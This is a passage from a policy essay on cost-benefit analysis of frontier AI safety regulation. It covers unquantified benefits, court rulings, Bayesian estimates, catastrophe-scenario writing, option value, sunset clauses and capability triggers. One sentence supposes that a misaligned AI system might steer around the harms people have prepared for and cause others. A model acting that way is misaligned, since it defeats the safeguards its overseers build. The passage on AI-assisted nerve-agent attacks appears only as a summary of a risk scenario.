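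In 15 of the 45 analyses, the measured benefits were, or may have been, lower than the costs. In eight of those 15, EPA had described the unmeasured benefits as important, so comparing the measured benefits with the costs could not show whether the rule was worthwhile. Circular A-4 recommends a break-even analysis in such cases, but EPA did one for only three of the eight.

EPA sometimes wrote "+B" in its totals to stand for the missing benefits, but people who use the totals later tend to drop it. OMB's 2014 report to Congress put the yearly net benefits of federal regulation in President Obama's first term at $200 billion, and noted only several pages later that such figures were neither precise nor complete. Sinden calls this "false formality." An analyst subtracts a fairly complete estimate of costs from an incomplete estimate of benefits and treats the difference as the value of the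 rule.

The 80 percent figure covers only one agency and mostly air pollution rules. It also relies on EPA's adjectives, and an agency defending a rule has some reason to choose strong ones. But other counts also show that agencies often leave costs or benefits unquantified. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Certainty*, studied 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 and found full numbers for both costs and benefits in only two. In 47 cases, the agency had no number for any benefit. According to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 36.7 percent of the 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal 2023, excluding rules that only transfer money.

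An agency can also stop quantifying benefits it used to quantify. EPA had put numbers on the health benefits of such rules for about 30 years, but it did not do so in its January 2026 rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines. It said the estimates were too uncertain, yet it still reported the costs and savings to businesses in dollars. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, expect this to make health less prominent in any judgment of the policy. An official who wanted to leave AI disasters out of an analysis could give the same explanation with better reason, because scientists know far more about air pollution than about AI disasters.

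Agencies may even decide against proposing a rule because some of its benefits have not been quantified. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor who worked at the EPA under Obama, reported that White House review made staff there deeply wary of rules with high costs relative to their measured benefits.

### Benefits in court

Judges often accept benefits that agencies have not measured, but some have been stricter. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have required companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in the voting materials they send out. The court faulted the commission for failing to quantify certain costs or explain why it could not, and for relying on weak evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance.

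In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an older case about asbestos, another appeals court said that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but could not shift it wholesale. If the example rule cost $500 million and its only measured benefit were $54 million, the agency would be relying on unquantified benefits for a wholesale shift.

Masur and Posner (2017) report in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* that nearly all the scholars who have written about these court decisions condemned them, but they defend the courts. They consider the agencies' analyses seriously defective and expect judges to examine such work more closely in future. An AI agency that expects the same will want at least a rough numerical estimate of its rule's main benefit.

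The Supreme Court left more room for qualitative assessment in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). EPA had decided to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants without considering cost, and the court held that it had to consider cost first. Sinden notes that the court had never before read an environmental statute as requiring an agency to consider costs. But the court did not require a formal analysis that assigned a money value to every advantage and disadvantage.

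The case also shows how misleading a partial estimate can be. EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It put the measurable benefits of reducing the toxic emissions at only $4 million to $6 million, although the accompanying cut in fine particles was worth tens of billions. For mercury, EPA had counted only the loss of IQ in children whose mothers ate contaminated fish during pregnancy, and it included only fish that people had caught themselves in inland waters. It also deducted the cost of the extra schooling that children with higher IQs tend to get. One study that Sinden cites suggests that the benefits to the heart and blood vessels may be about 17 times the benefits to IQ.

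### A best guess that the agency updates

Masur and Posner want agencies to state a number anyway. An agency should first look for data it has overlooked, then try to produce new data. If neither works, its staff should make a reasonable guess from their experience and update it with Bayesian methods as evidence comes in. Without numbers, they argue, agencies may regulate too much or too little, because nobody can tell whether an unmeasured benefit exceeds the cost.

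For the example rule, suppose the staff guess that outside testers will catch 40 percent of dangerous models, and are about as confident as if they had seen the testers catch 4 out of 10. As in the break-even example, half of all disasters start with a model the rule covers, and the developer's fix works half the time, so the rule removes 10 percent of the risk. The staff also guess that the million-death disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The rule's benefit is then $1.3 billion a year.

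Researchers now plant dangerous abilities in 50 models, and the testers find 10 of them. The staff's new estimate of the detection rate is

(4 + 10) / (10 + 50) ≈ 23 percent

and the benefit falls to about $760 million, still more than the rule costs. If the testers had found only 5, the estimate would have fallen to 15 percent and the benefit to about $490 million, slightly less than the cost.

This is a sensible way to treat the detection rate, but the experiment doesn't test the staff's guess of 1 in 1,000. If they had guessed 1 in 100,000, the rule would have failed even with perfect testers, because its benefit would be at most about $33 million a year. The staff could correct their guess only very slowly, by observing years without a disaster.

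The main objection to the proposal is that it creates false precision. A guess looks like a measurement when it appears in a table beside measured costs, and the agency may end up defending it in court instead of revising it. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, writes that cost-benefit analysis is difficult or perhaps impossible under Knightian uncertainty, when officials have no probabilities to use. He adds that officials' motives, strong emotions and information from interested parties can all lead to mistakes. Such mistakes would be hard to detect in a number based only on the staff's experience.

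Sinden sees the lack of data as an argument for other tools, such as feasibility standards, under which an agency requires the strictest protection that is technically and economically achievable. For frontier AI, that could mean the best tests and security that developers can afford. An agency could write such a standard without estimating the probability of a disaster. But it would not learn whether the last $100 million of testing was worth the money, and companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars could have to spend a great deal.

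### Dark speculation

A matrix or a best guess can cover only harms that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way of finding more of them. They divide possible catastrophes into events that people have observed, events that people have imagined but not yet seen, and events that nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The process has six steps:

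1. An agency, which could also be an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, with the people and machines involved and what each of them does.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. They play no part in writing the story.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that actually happen.
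4. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story and starts again.

The model adds up the expected losses:

expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly rate × average loss) over all observed and imagined kinds of event

Suppose that AI incidents of a familiar kind happen five times a year and cost $100 million each, or $500 million a year. The example's 10,000-death disaster, which the underwriters put at 1 in 1,000 a year, and its million-death disaster, which they put at 1 in 100,000, each add $130 million in expected annual loss, bringing the total to $760 million. An analyst who looks only at past events would count only $500 million. In the model, an analyst without a formal process may still happen to notice some of the imagined risks. If the chance of noticing each one is 20 percent, the analyst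 will miss $208 million of expected annual loss on average.

The stories can also show where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down. A government that monitored requests to AI models could have responded to this one by checking laboratories for the materials. An agency could use the same story to ask what the example rule would have changed. The rule might have helped if the model came from a frontier developer and the outside testers had noticed that it could design nerve agents, but it would have done nothing if the terrorist had used a specialized chemistry program. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which researchers showed that such a program could generate toxic compounds, including a known nerve agent.

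### The bomb in Atlanta

The proposal builds on the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The program's 2024 request describes a car bomb with radioactive cesium that explodes in downtown Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It gives the street corner, the size of the bomb, the wind speed and direction, and the neighborhoods the contamination would reach. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the losses from interrupted business and the cost of workers' compensation claims.

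Carpenter's August 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers would extend this exercise to AI, but Atlanta is a precedent for only half of dark speculation, because insurers estimate how much they would lose in the attack but not how likely it is. An agency writing an AI rule needs the likelihood even more. Insurers also report only their own payouts. If they exclude AI from their policies, as many have asked permission to do, they could truthfully answer that an AI disaster would cost them very little. The government would have to ask for the total loss, including deaths and uninsured damage, which is further from an insurer's ordinary work.

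A good loss estimate would still help with a break-even analysis. If insurers put the total damage from an AI-assisted attack on payment systems at $200 billion, the example rule would break even by lowering the yearly probability of such an attack by 1 in 400.

### Vivid stories and inflated probabilities

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable but can make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on this in 1983. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

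Carpenter and colleagues separate writers from underwriters to prevent such errors. Underwriters who did not invent a story can judge it dispassionately and decide that it has almost no chance of happening. The paper also considers underwriters who share the writers' fears. One alarming story can then push the estimate past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates can offset it.

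But the mathematics assumes much of what a trial would have to show. The model treats the underwriters' errors about losses as random and averaging zero, whereas vividness would tend to push everyone's estimates in the same direction. The version with calm underwriters assumes they make smaller errors about larger disasters, although they have the least experience with the largest ones. The paper measures the ordinary analyst's error against the speculators' estimate rather than the true risk, so the ordinary analyst comes out worse almost by definition.

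The paper reports no field trial and suggests that the best way to find out whether the process is useless is to try it. Researchers could test the effect of vivid detail in a small trial by giving some underwriters a one-sentence summary of a disaster and others the full story. If those who read the full story give a higher probability, the detail has misled them, because the story is only one way the summarized disaster could happen.

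Adding up the stories can also count the same danger more than once. The exact attack in the Atlanta scenario will almost certainly never happen, so the underwriters have to estimate the chance of something like it. Suppose the writers produce ten versions of one attack, and the underwriters give each version a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The expected losses add up to $1.3 billion a year, but if all ten versions describe the same danger, the right figure is $130 million. The agency would have to sort the stories into non-overlapping classes before adding up their losses.

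Publishing the stories is also risky because terrorists could learn from them. A misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might avoid the harms people have prepared for and cause others instead. Keeping some stories secret would reduce both risks, but fewer people could then correct the estimates.

### When severe harm disappears and when it takes over

The same facts about the example rule can lead readers to opposite conclusions, depending on how an impact assessment presents them. If the summary table lists a cost of $500 million and puts "not quantified" under benefits, many readers will see the rule as a net loss of $500 million. If the assessment instead opens with five pages on the subway attack and gives no probability, readers will find it hard to object to a cost of $500 million, or even $50 billion.

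Officials tend to overlook severe harm when it has no number and the effects listed beside it do, or when it shares the top band of a scale with much smaller harms. Severe harm tends to dominate an assessment when officials plan around the worst scenario anyone has written. Carpenter and colleagues warn against this, and say that an exercise that imagines the end of the world should also consider how people would respond to the threat.

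An agency can reduce both errors by printing a break-even threshold next to the story. It could write that an attack like the one described would kill about 10,000 people, and that the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 260. Readers would then know how much the rule has to achieve. The threshold would be a hundred times higher for a rule that cost a hundred times as much.

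The agency should also commission stories about the rule's costs, because dark speculation deals only with catastrophes and its model leaves out the benefits of AI. A writer could describe a patient who dies because outside testing delayed the discovery of a drug, and underwriters could estimate how many such patients there would be.

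## Acting now, waiting, and rules that can be revised

An agency that cannot tell today whether a danger is real may be able to tell next year. It can therefore wait instead of adopting or rejecting a rule now, and its cost-benefit analysis should include what it would learn while waiting. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value in 1974, using the example of a proposal to develop wild land. If the land stays wild this year, people can still build on it next year, but once they build, they cannot get the wild land back. If people will know more next year about what the wild land is worth, an analyst who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will favor building too often, because building gives up the chance to use the new information. The French economist Claude Henry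 published a similar result the same year.

In the land example, only building is irreversible. With a safety rule for frontier AI, both waiting and acting can cause irreversible losses. If the government waits, a disaster may happen that nobody can undo. If it acts, developers may spend money they can never recover on secure buildings and testing laboratories, or abandon products that would have done some good. When to act therefore depends on the size of each loss and on how quickly anyone will learn the truth, and cannot be settled just by noting that a catastrophe is permanent or that bad rules are hard to repeal.

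### The example rule, this year or next

Suppose that if the hazard is real, the example rule lowers the yearly chance of the million-death disaster by 1 in 1,000 and averts $13 billion of expected loss a year. If the hazard is not real, the rule averts nothing. The rule costs $500 million a year either way. After one year everyone learns whether the hazard is real, even if the government has not adopted the rule, and from then on the rule is in force only if it is.

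Acting now and waiting a year lead to the same policy from the second year on, so only the first year matters. Acting now gains $12.5 billion if the hazard is real and loses $0.5 billion if it is not. If q is the probability that the hazard is real, acting now is better when

q × 12.5 > (1 − q) × 0.5

which means when q is above 0.5/13, or about 4 percent. This is an ordinary break-even test for a single year. A government that can repeal a rule freely gives up no option by adopting it.

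Now suppose that adoption also sinks $5 billion in buildings and equipment. If the hazard is real, developers would have had to spend that money a year later anyway, so acting early wastes it only when the hazard is not real. The loss from a false alarm rises to $5.5 billion, and the threshold rises to 5.5/18, or about 31 percent. In general,

threshold = (yearly cost + sunk cost) / (yearly loss averted + sunk cost)

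An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss the value of waiting. Suppose the probability that the hazard is real, q, is 20 percent, and that a real hazard would last ten years. Without discounting, adopting the rule now and repealing it next year if the hazard proves unreal has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (10 × 12.5 − 5) − 0.8 × 5.5 = $19.6 billion, so the rule passes easily. But waiting a year and adopting the rule only if the hazard proves real has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (9 × 12.5 − 5) = $21.5 billion, which is $1.9 billion more.

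The 31 percent threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. These are the thresholds when one of them changes:

| Assumption | Act now if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| Adoption sinks $5 billion | 31% |
| Half of the $5 billion is useful even if the hazard is not real | 19% |
| The disaster would do twice as much damage | 18% |
| The government needs two more years to put a rule in force after learning the truth | 13% |
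| Learning the truth takes five years | 11% |
| Adoption sinks nothing | 4% |

Better security would prevent some ordinary theft even without a disaster, so the second row is probably more realistic than the first. The third row is plausible too, because the $13 trillion loss includes only deaths.

### When only the disaster reveals the truth

Waiting helps only if information arrives before the harm. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and the rule cuts that chance by a tenth. A government that starts with a 20 percent estimate that the hazard is real should lower it to 19.8 percent after a year without a disaster, and to 18.4 percent after ten such years. It will have learned almost nothing from waiting. If a disaster then shows that the hazard is real, a million people will have died, and the rule can help prevent only later disasters.

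The realistic choice is then between having the rule for a long time and not having it. Over 20 years the rule would cost $15 billion, including the sunk $5 billion, and avert $260 billion of expected loss if the hazard is real. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if q is above 15/260, or about 6 percent. That is less than a fifth of the threshold when the truth came out by itself after a year.

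The government may also have to act to get some information. Outside tests show what models can do, and they account for only $80 million a year of the example rule's cost. Suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the hazard is real, and nothing else would. With q at 20 percent, adopting the whole rule for 20 years without first finding out has an expected net benefit of $37 billion. Testing for a year, and then adopting the rule only if the hazard is real, has an expected net benefit of about $46 billion. No actual test is that conclusive, but the calculation shows why an agency might adopt the informative part of a rule before the expensive parts.

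### Rinehart's case for waiting

The best-known version of this argument in the AI debate favors waiting. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows an idea from corporate finance, where a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator has a similar option because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve. AI companies move faster than governments, which writers on technology call the pacing problem, but Rinehart argues that a widening gap is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise. Rinehart also thinks existing law covers a good deal, citing more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection, product recalls and the courts.

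Rinehart concedes that the regulator's option creates uncertainty for companies. Meta, for example, may support a federal law on children's apps partly because one clear law carries less legal risk than many state laws and court cases. This uncertainty is a cost of waiting, but probably a modest one. If uncertainty about the example rule cost developers $300 million a year, the threshold for acting now would fall from 31 to 29 percent.

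The argument works well for harms that start small and show up quickly, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot. For existential risk, Rinehart says only that detection matters more than prevention and that rushed state laws are the wrong tool. Detection helps if it comes before the harm and somebody can still act on it. Once thieves have copied a model, its developer cannot recall it the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty toaster. The essay names the value of waiting but does not estimate it or compare it with the loss that might occur in the meantime.

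### Building capacity before regulating

A government that waits also has to be able to act once it knows enough. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to prepare. The paper assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict what it will be like, that it will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

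Their program includes reports from developers to government, protection for whistleblowers, better-paid technical staff, government testing of models and stronger defenses against theft. They consider the burden on companies negligible. They say the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The department itself estimated 5,000 hours of work a year, which is much more than they describe but still a small burden.

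In the timing example, if the government needs two extra years to hire staff and write a rule after learning that the hazard is real, the delay costs $25 billion. With a 10 percent chance that the hazard is real, being ready to act at once is therefore worth $2.5 billion. An unprepared government should also regulate sooner, when that chance reaches 13 percent instead of the 31 percent that applies to a prepared one, so opponents of early rules have a reason to support spending on capacity.

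Winter and Bullock go much further and want governments to spend almost without limit. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify it a thousand times over. Their argument has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging, and it does not help an agency choose between two programs. The agency could instead ask how many months each program would save and what those months are worth.

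They would probably accept only part of the example rule. They support independent evaluations, and audits once reporting is in place. For security, they prefer voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts. Delay accounts for half of the rule's $500 million cost, and they most want to avoid slowing innovation.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their program because a government could abuse them. Bullock (2026) adds that the strategy is compatible with liability law and private regulators, and that people who want strict rules now should still prefer it to the status quo. Neither text gives a probability or test result at which preparation should end and regulation begin, so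 a government can always decide to prepare for another year.

### Caution with room for revision

The same theory can also support acting early. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) reviews break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle as ways to assess AI rules. The paper, published by Harvard and later by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, concludes that standard cost-benefit analysis does not easily handle a risk of near-existential harm, and that policymakers should err on the side of caution. Gibson and Tang treat regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, so officials have to keep monitoring the rule and be willing to reopen it. They take the idea of a standardized metric of regulatory risk from environmental regulation, and also want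 more robust qualitative reasoning.

Rinehart counts the option to delay a rule. Gibson and Tang also count the options to revise and abandon it, which a government has only after adopting the rule. In the timing example, free repeal lowers the threshold from 31 to 4 percent, so these later options are worth a lot if the government can use them. If repeal is slow or politically impossible, a cautious rule costs more than the theory suggests.

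Gibson, who chaired the committee that checks British impact assessments, has applied real options to legislation. In a 2024 paper, described in SLG Economics' *Watch out for Stephen Gibson’s latest appearances*, he and Jonathan Cave point out that an act of Parliament often gives ministers the opportunity, but not the obligation, to write detailed regulations later. Parliament could pass such an act for AI testing now and leave the costly requirements until ministers see a need for them. This would reduce democratic control, because Parliament examines ministers' regulations much less closely than bills.

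### Models of release and testing

Several economists have modeled how fast to release a risky technology while people are still learning how risky it is. Their advice differs largely because they assume the information comes from different sources.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a new technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be dangerous. Some industries could not switch back after a disaster. They assume that society becomes more confident in the technology's safety as time passes without a disaster. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason for slower adoption, because society has more to lose from being stuck with a dangerous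 technology. Companies that ignore part of the damage adopt it too fast.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this advice depends on the source of information. If regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI, that generally favors faster adoption, because wider use reveals the harms sooner. Suppose a flaw affects one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while one with 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Learning from wider use is reasonable when the flaw gives someone wrong tax advice and can then be fixed, but not when it could help that one user build a weapon.

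*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a regulator who chooses how much to learn. The model has two periods, one developer and N households. Each additional user gains u, net of any harm to themselves, but also imposes a small expected harm h on every household and on the developer. Release is good for society if u is at least (N + 1) × h, but the developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the product whenever u is at least h.

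Before a full release, the product can go to n test users, which reveals useful information with probability (n/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to be informative, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly the probability rises with the size of the test. When the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best number of test users is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

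where Λ is the expected gain per person from a better decision later, divided by the expected net harm from one more test user now. With 100 million people, κ at 1 million, α at one half and Λ at 0.004, all invented figures, the test should have 40,000 users and a 20 percent chance of being informative. If the information were worth twice as much, the test should have 160,000 users and a 40 percent chance.

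A tax equal to the actual damage would lead the developer to make these choices if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. In the model, however, developers are more optimistic than the regulator, so they expect a small tax bill and release too much. The regulator could adjust the tax for a developer's optimism, but the developer would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the product to a test of a set size, then approves or withdraws it after seeing the results.

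This is fairly strong theoretical support for testing before release, but two assumptions limit it for catastrophes. They are that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test is safe, and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. But one malicious person among 40,000 test users could do nearly all the damage, and nobody can withdraw a model that has been stolen or published. In the revised paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow for beliefs that include catastrophic harm but keep both assumptions. They also point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of a developer limiting access to learn about risks. If the developer's security holds, the example rule fits the two assumptions better than a public trial does, because its outside testers are a few specialists.

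### Promising both safety and speed

A delay can also make models safer, if researchers use the time to work on safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for new abilities. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from getting ahead. The regulator must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

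Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, not measurements. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total. If research were only 57 percent as productive as assumed, it would need the full 30 months. If it were any less productive, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

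Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The developer spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a year later that schedule uses an eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety.

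Better evidence about safety research reduces the service value that customers lose under the promises. If the regulator can only rule out productivity below 69 percent, customers lose the 13 percent of five-year service value mentioned earlier. If it can rule out anything below the assumed level, they need to lose only 4.1 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because risky models stay in use longer before development is complete. In that case, one of the rules Gan examines would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

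A risk that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would still add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, although the policies Gan simulates stay well below that. The result also doesn't support delay for its own sake, because the example rule's half-month wait for each model would reduce the risk in this way only if somebody used the time to fix what the testers found.

Being able to revise a rule is sometimes worth little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares rules that a regulator fixes before learning how safety research works and rules that it chooses afterwards. In the cases tested, the rules fixed early do only slightly worse, unless safety work also makes models more capable. Information has option value only if it could change the decision, and in most of these cases, knowing how safety research works would hardly have changed the best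 rule.

### Sunset clauses

Governments can build revision into a rule with a sunset clause, which makes the rule expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. At the example rule's yearly cost, a useless rule that stays in force for ten years wastes $5 billion, as much as the sunk buildings in the timing example. If the rule expired one year after the truth became known, and adopting it created no other sunk costs, a false alarm would waste $1 billion in total, and the threshold for acting now would be about 7 percent.

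But a sunset clause can end a rule that people need. Suppose that, if the hazard is real, legislators have a 1-in-5 chance of letting the rule lapse for a year. The expected loss is $2.5 billion, and the threshold rises to 9 percent. With a 1-in-5 chance of a five-year lapse, the expected loss would be $12.5 billion, which cancels the entire gain from acting a year early.

Congress created the federal terrorism insurance program in 2002 for three years and had renewed it four times by the end of 2019. The program lapsed for almost two weeks in January 2015 because the Senate had gone home without voting on its renewal. Britain went further with a bill under which thousands of laws inherited from the European Union would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Gibson warned that this risked removing rules without considering their value. The government dropped the automatic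 expiry in May 2023 and instead listed about 600 laws for repeal.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends sunset provisions and mandatory periodic reviews for future AI rules. For a rule against rare disasters, the review should come well before the expiry date, so that legislators have its findings when they vote on renewal.

### Capability triggers

A rule can also stay inactive until a model reaches a specified ability. Such a rule costs little while models are harmless, and developers know in advance what it will require. Suppose this trigger would activate the example rule at once in 80 percent of the cases in which the hazard is real, a year late in the other 20 percent, and never by mistake. Compared with the trigger, adopting the rule now gains an expected $2.5 billion if the hazard is real and loses $5.5 billion if it is not. Adopting it now is therefore better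 only if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 69 percent.

The result depends on whether the trigger measures the right thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency set and update such definitions, since changing a statute takes another statute and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A trigger based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on cost, but it needs regular testing, so at least the testing requirement has to apply from the start.

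Companies may also change their behavior to avoid a trigger, for example by dividing one product into several models that each stay below the threshold. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* calls these "reactive" risks and recommends that regulators prepare for harm as well as try to prevent it. The time between trigger and harm matters just as much. If developing a security program takes a year and thieves could steal a newly dangerous model within a month, the trigger has to be an ability that appears at least a year before the dangerous one.

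### Do the reviews happen?

Governments often fail to carry out the reviews of rules that they promise. Since 2015, British law has generally required ministers to include a review clause in new regulations that affect business, usually with a first review within five years. Gibson's 2023 paper on these reviews includes the phrase "why they aren't done" in its subtitle and criticizes the low priority that governments give to evaluating existing rules.

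American experience is similar. A 1980 law requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. The Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged in 2021 that it had often failed to do so, and issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them on time. The next administration withdrew that rule before it took effect. Agencies probably neglect these reviews because they need the same staff to write new rules, and because few officials want to discover that their own rule failed.

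The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also change the computing threshold for the most powerful models without a new law. But Winter and Bullock point out that the act's basic definitions are fixed, including its focus on models instead of the companies that make them. The Commission proposed the first large revision in November 2025, after complaints about the burden on companies and long before the 2029 report. So the act proved open to revision, but the change came from political pressure rather than evidence from a scheduled review.

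For AI, a review every four years may also be too slow. In Gan's scenario, the period of greatest danger lasts 18 months at full speed. An agency could review the example rule every year at a modest cost if it decided in advance what to measure, such as how many planted dangers the testers find, how long the tests delay each model and how much they cost. In the earlier example with 50 altered models, using the staff's guess of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, the rule's benefits covered its costs if testers caught at least about 15 percent of dangerous models. The agency could write that figure into the rule, set aside money for the yearly trial, and commit to proposing better tests or repeal whenever the share caught falls below it.
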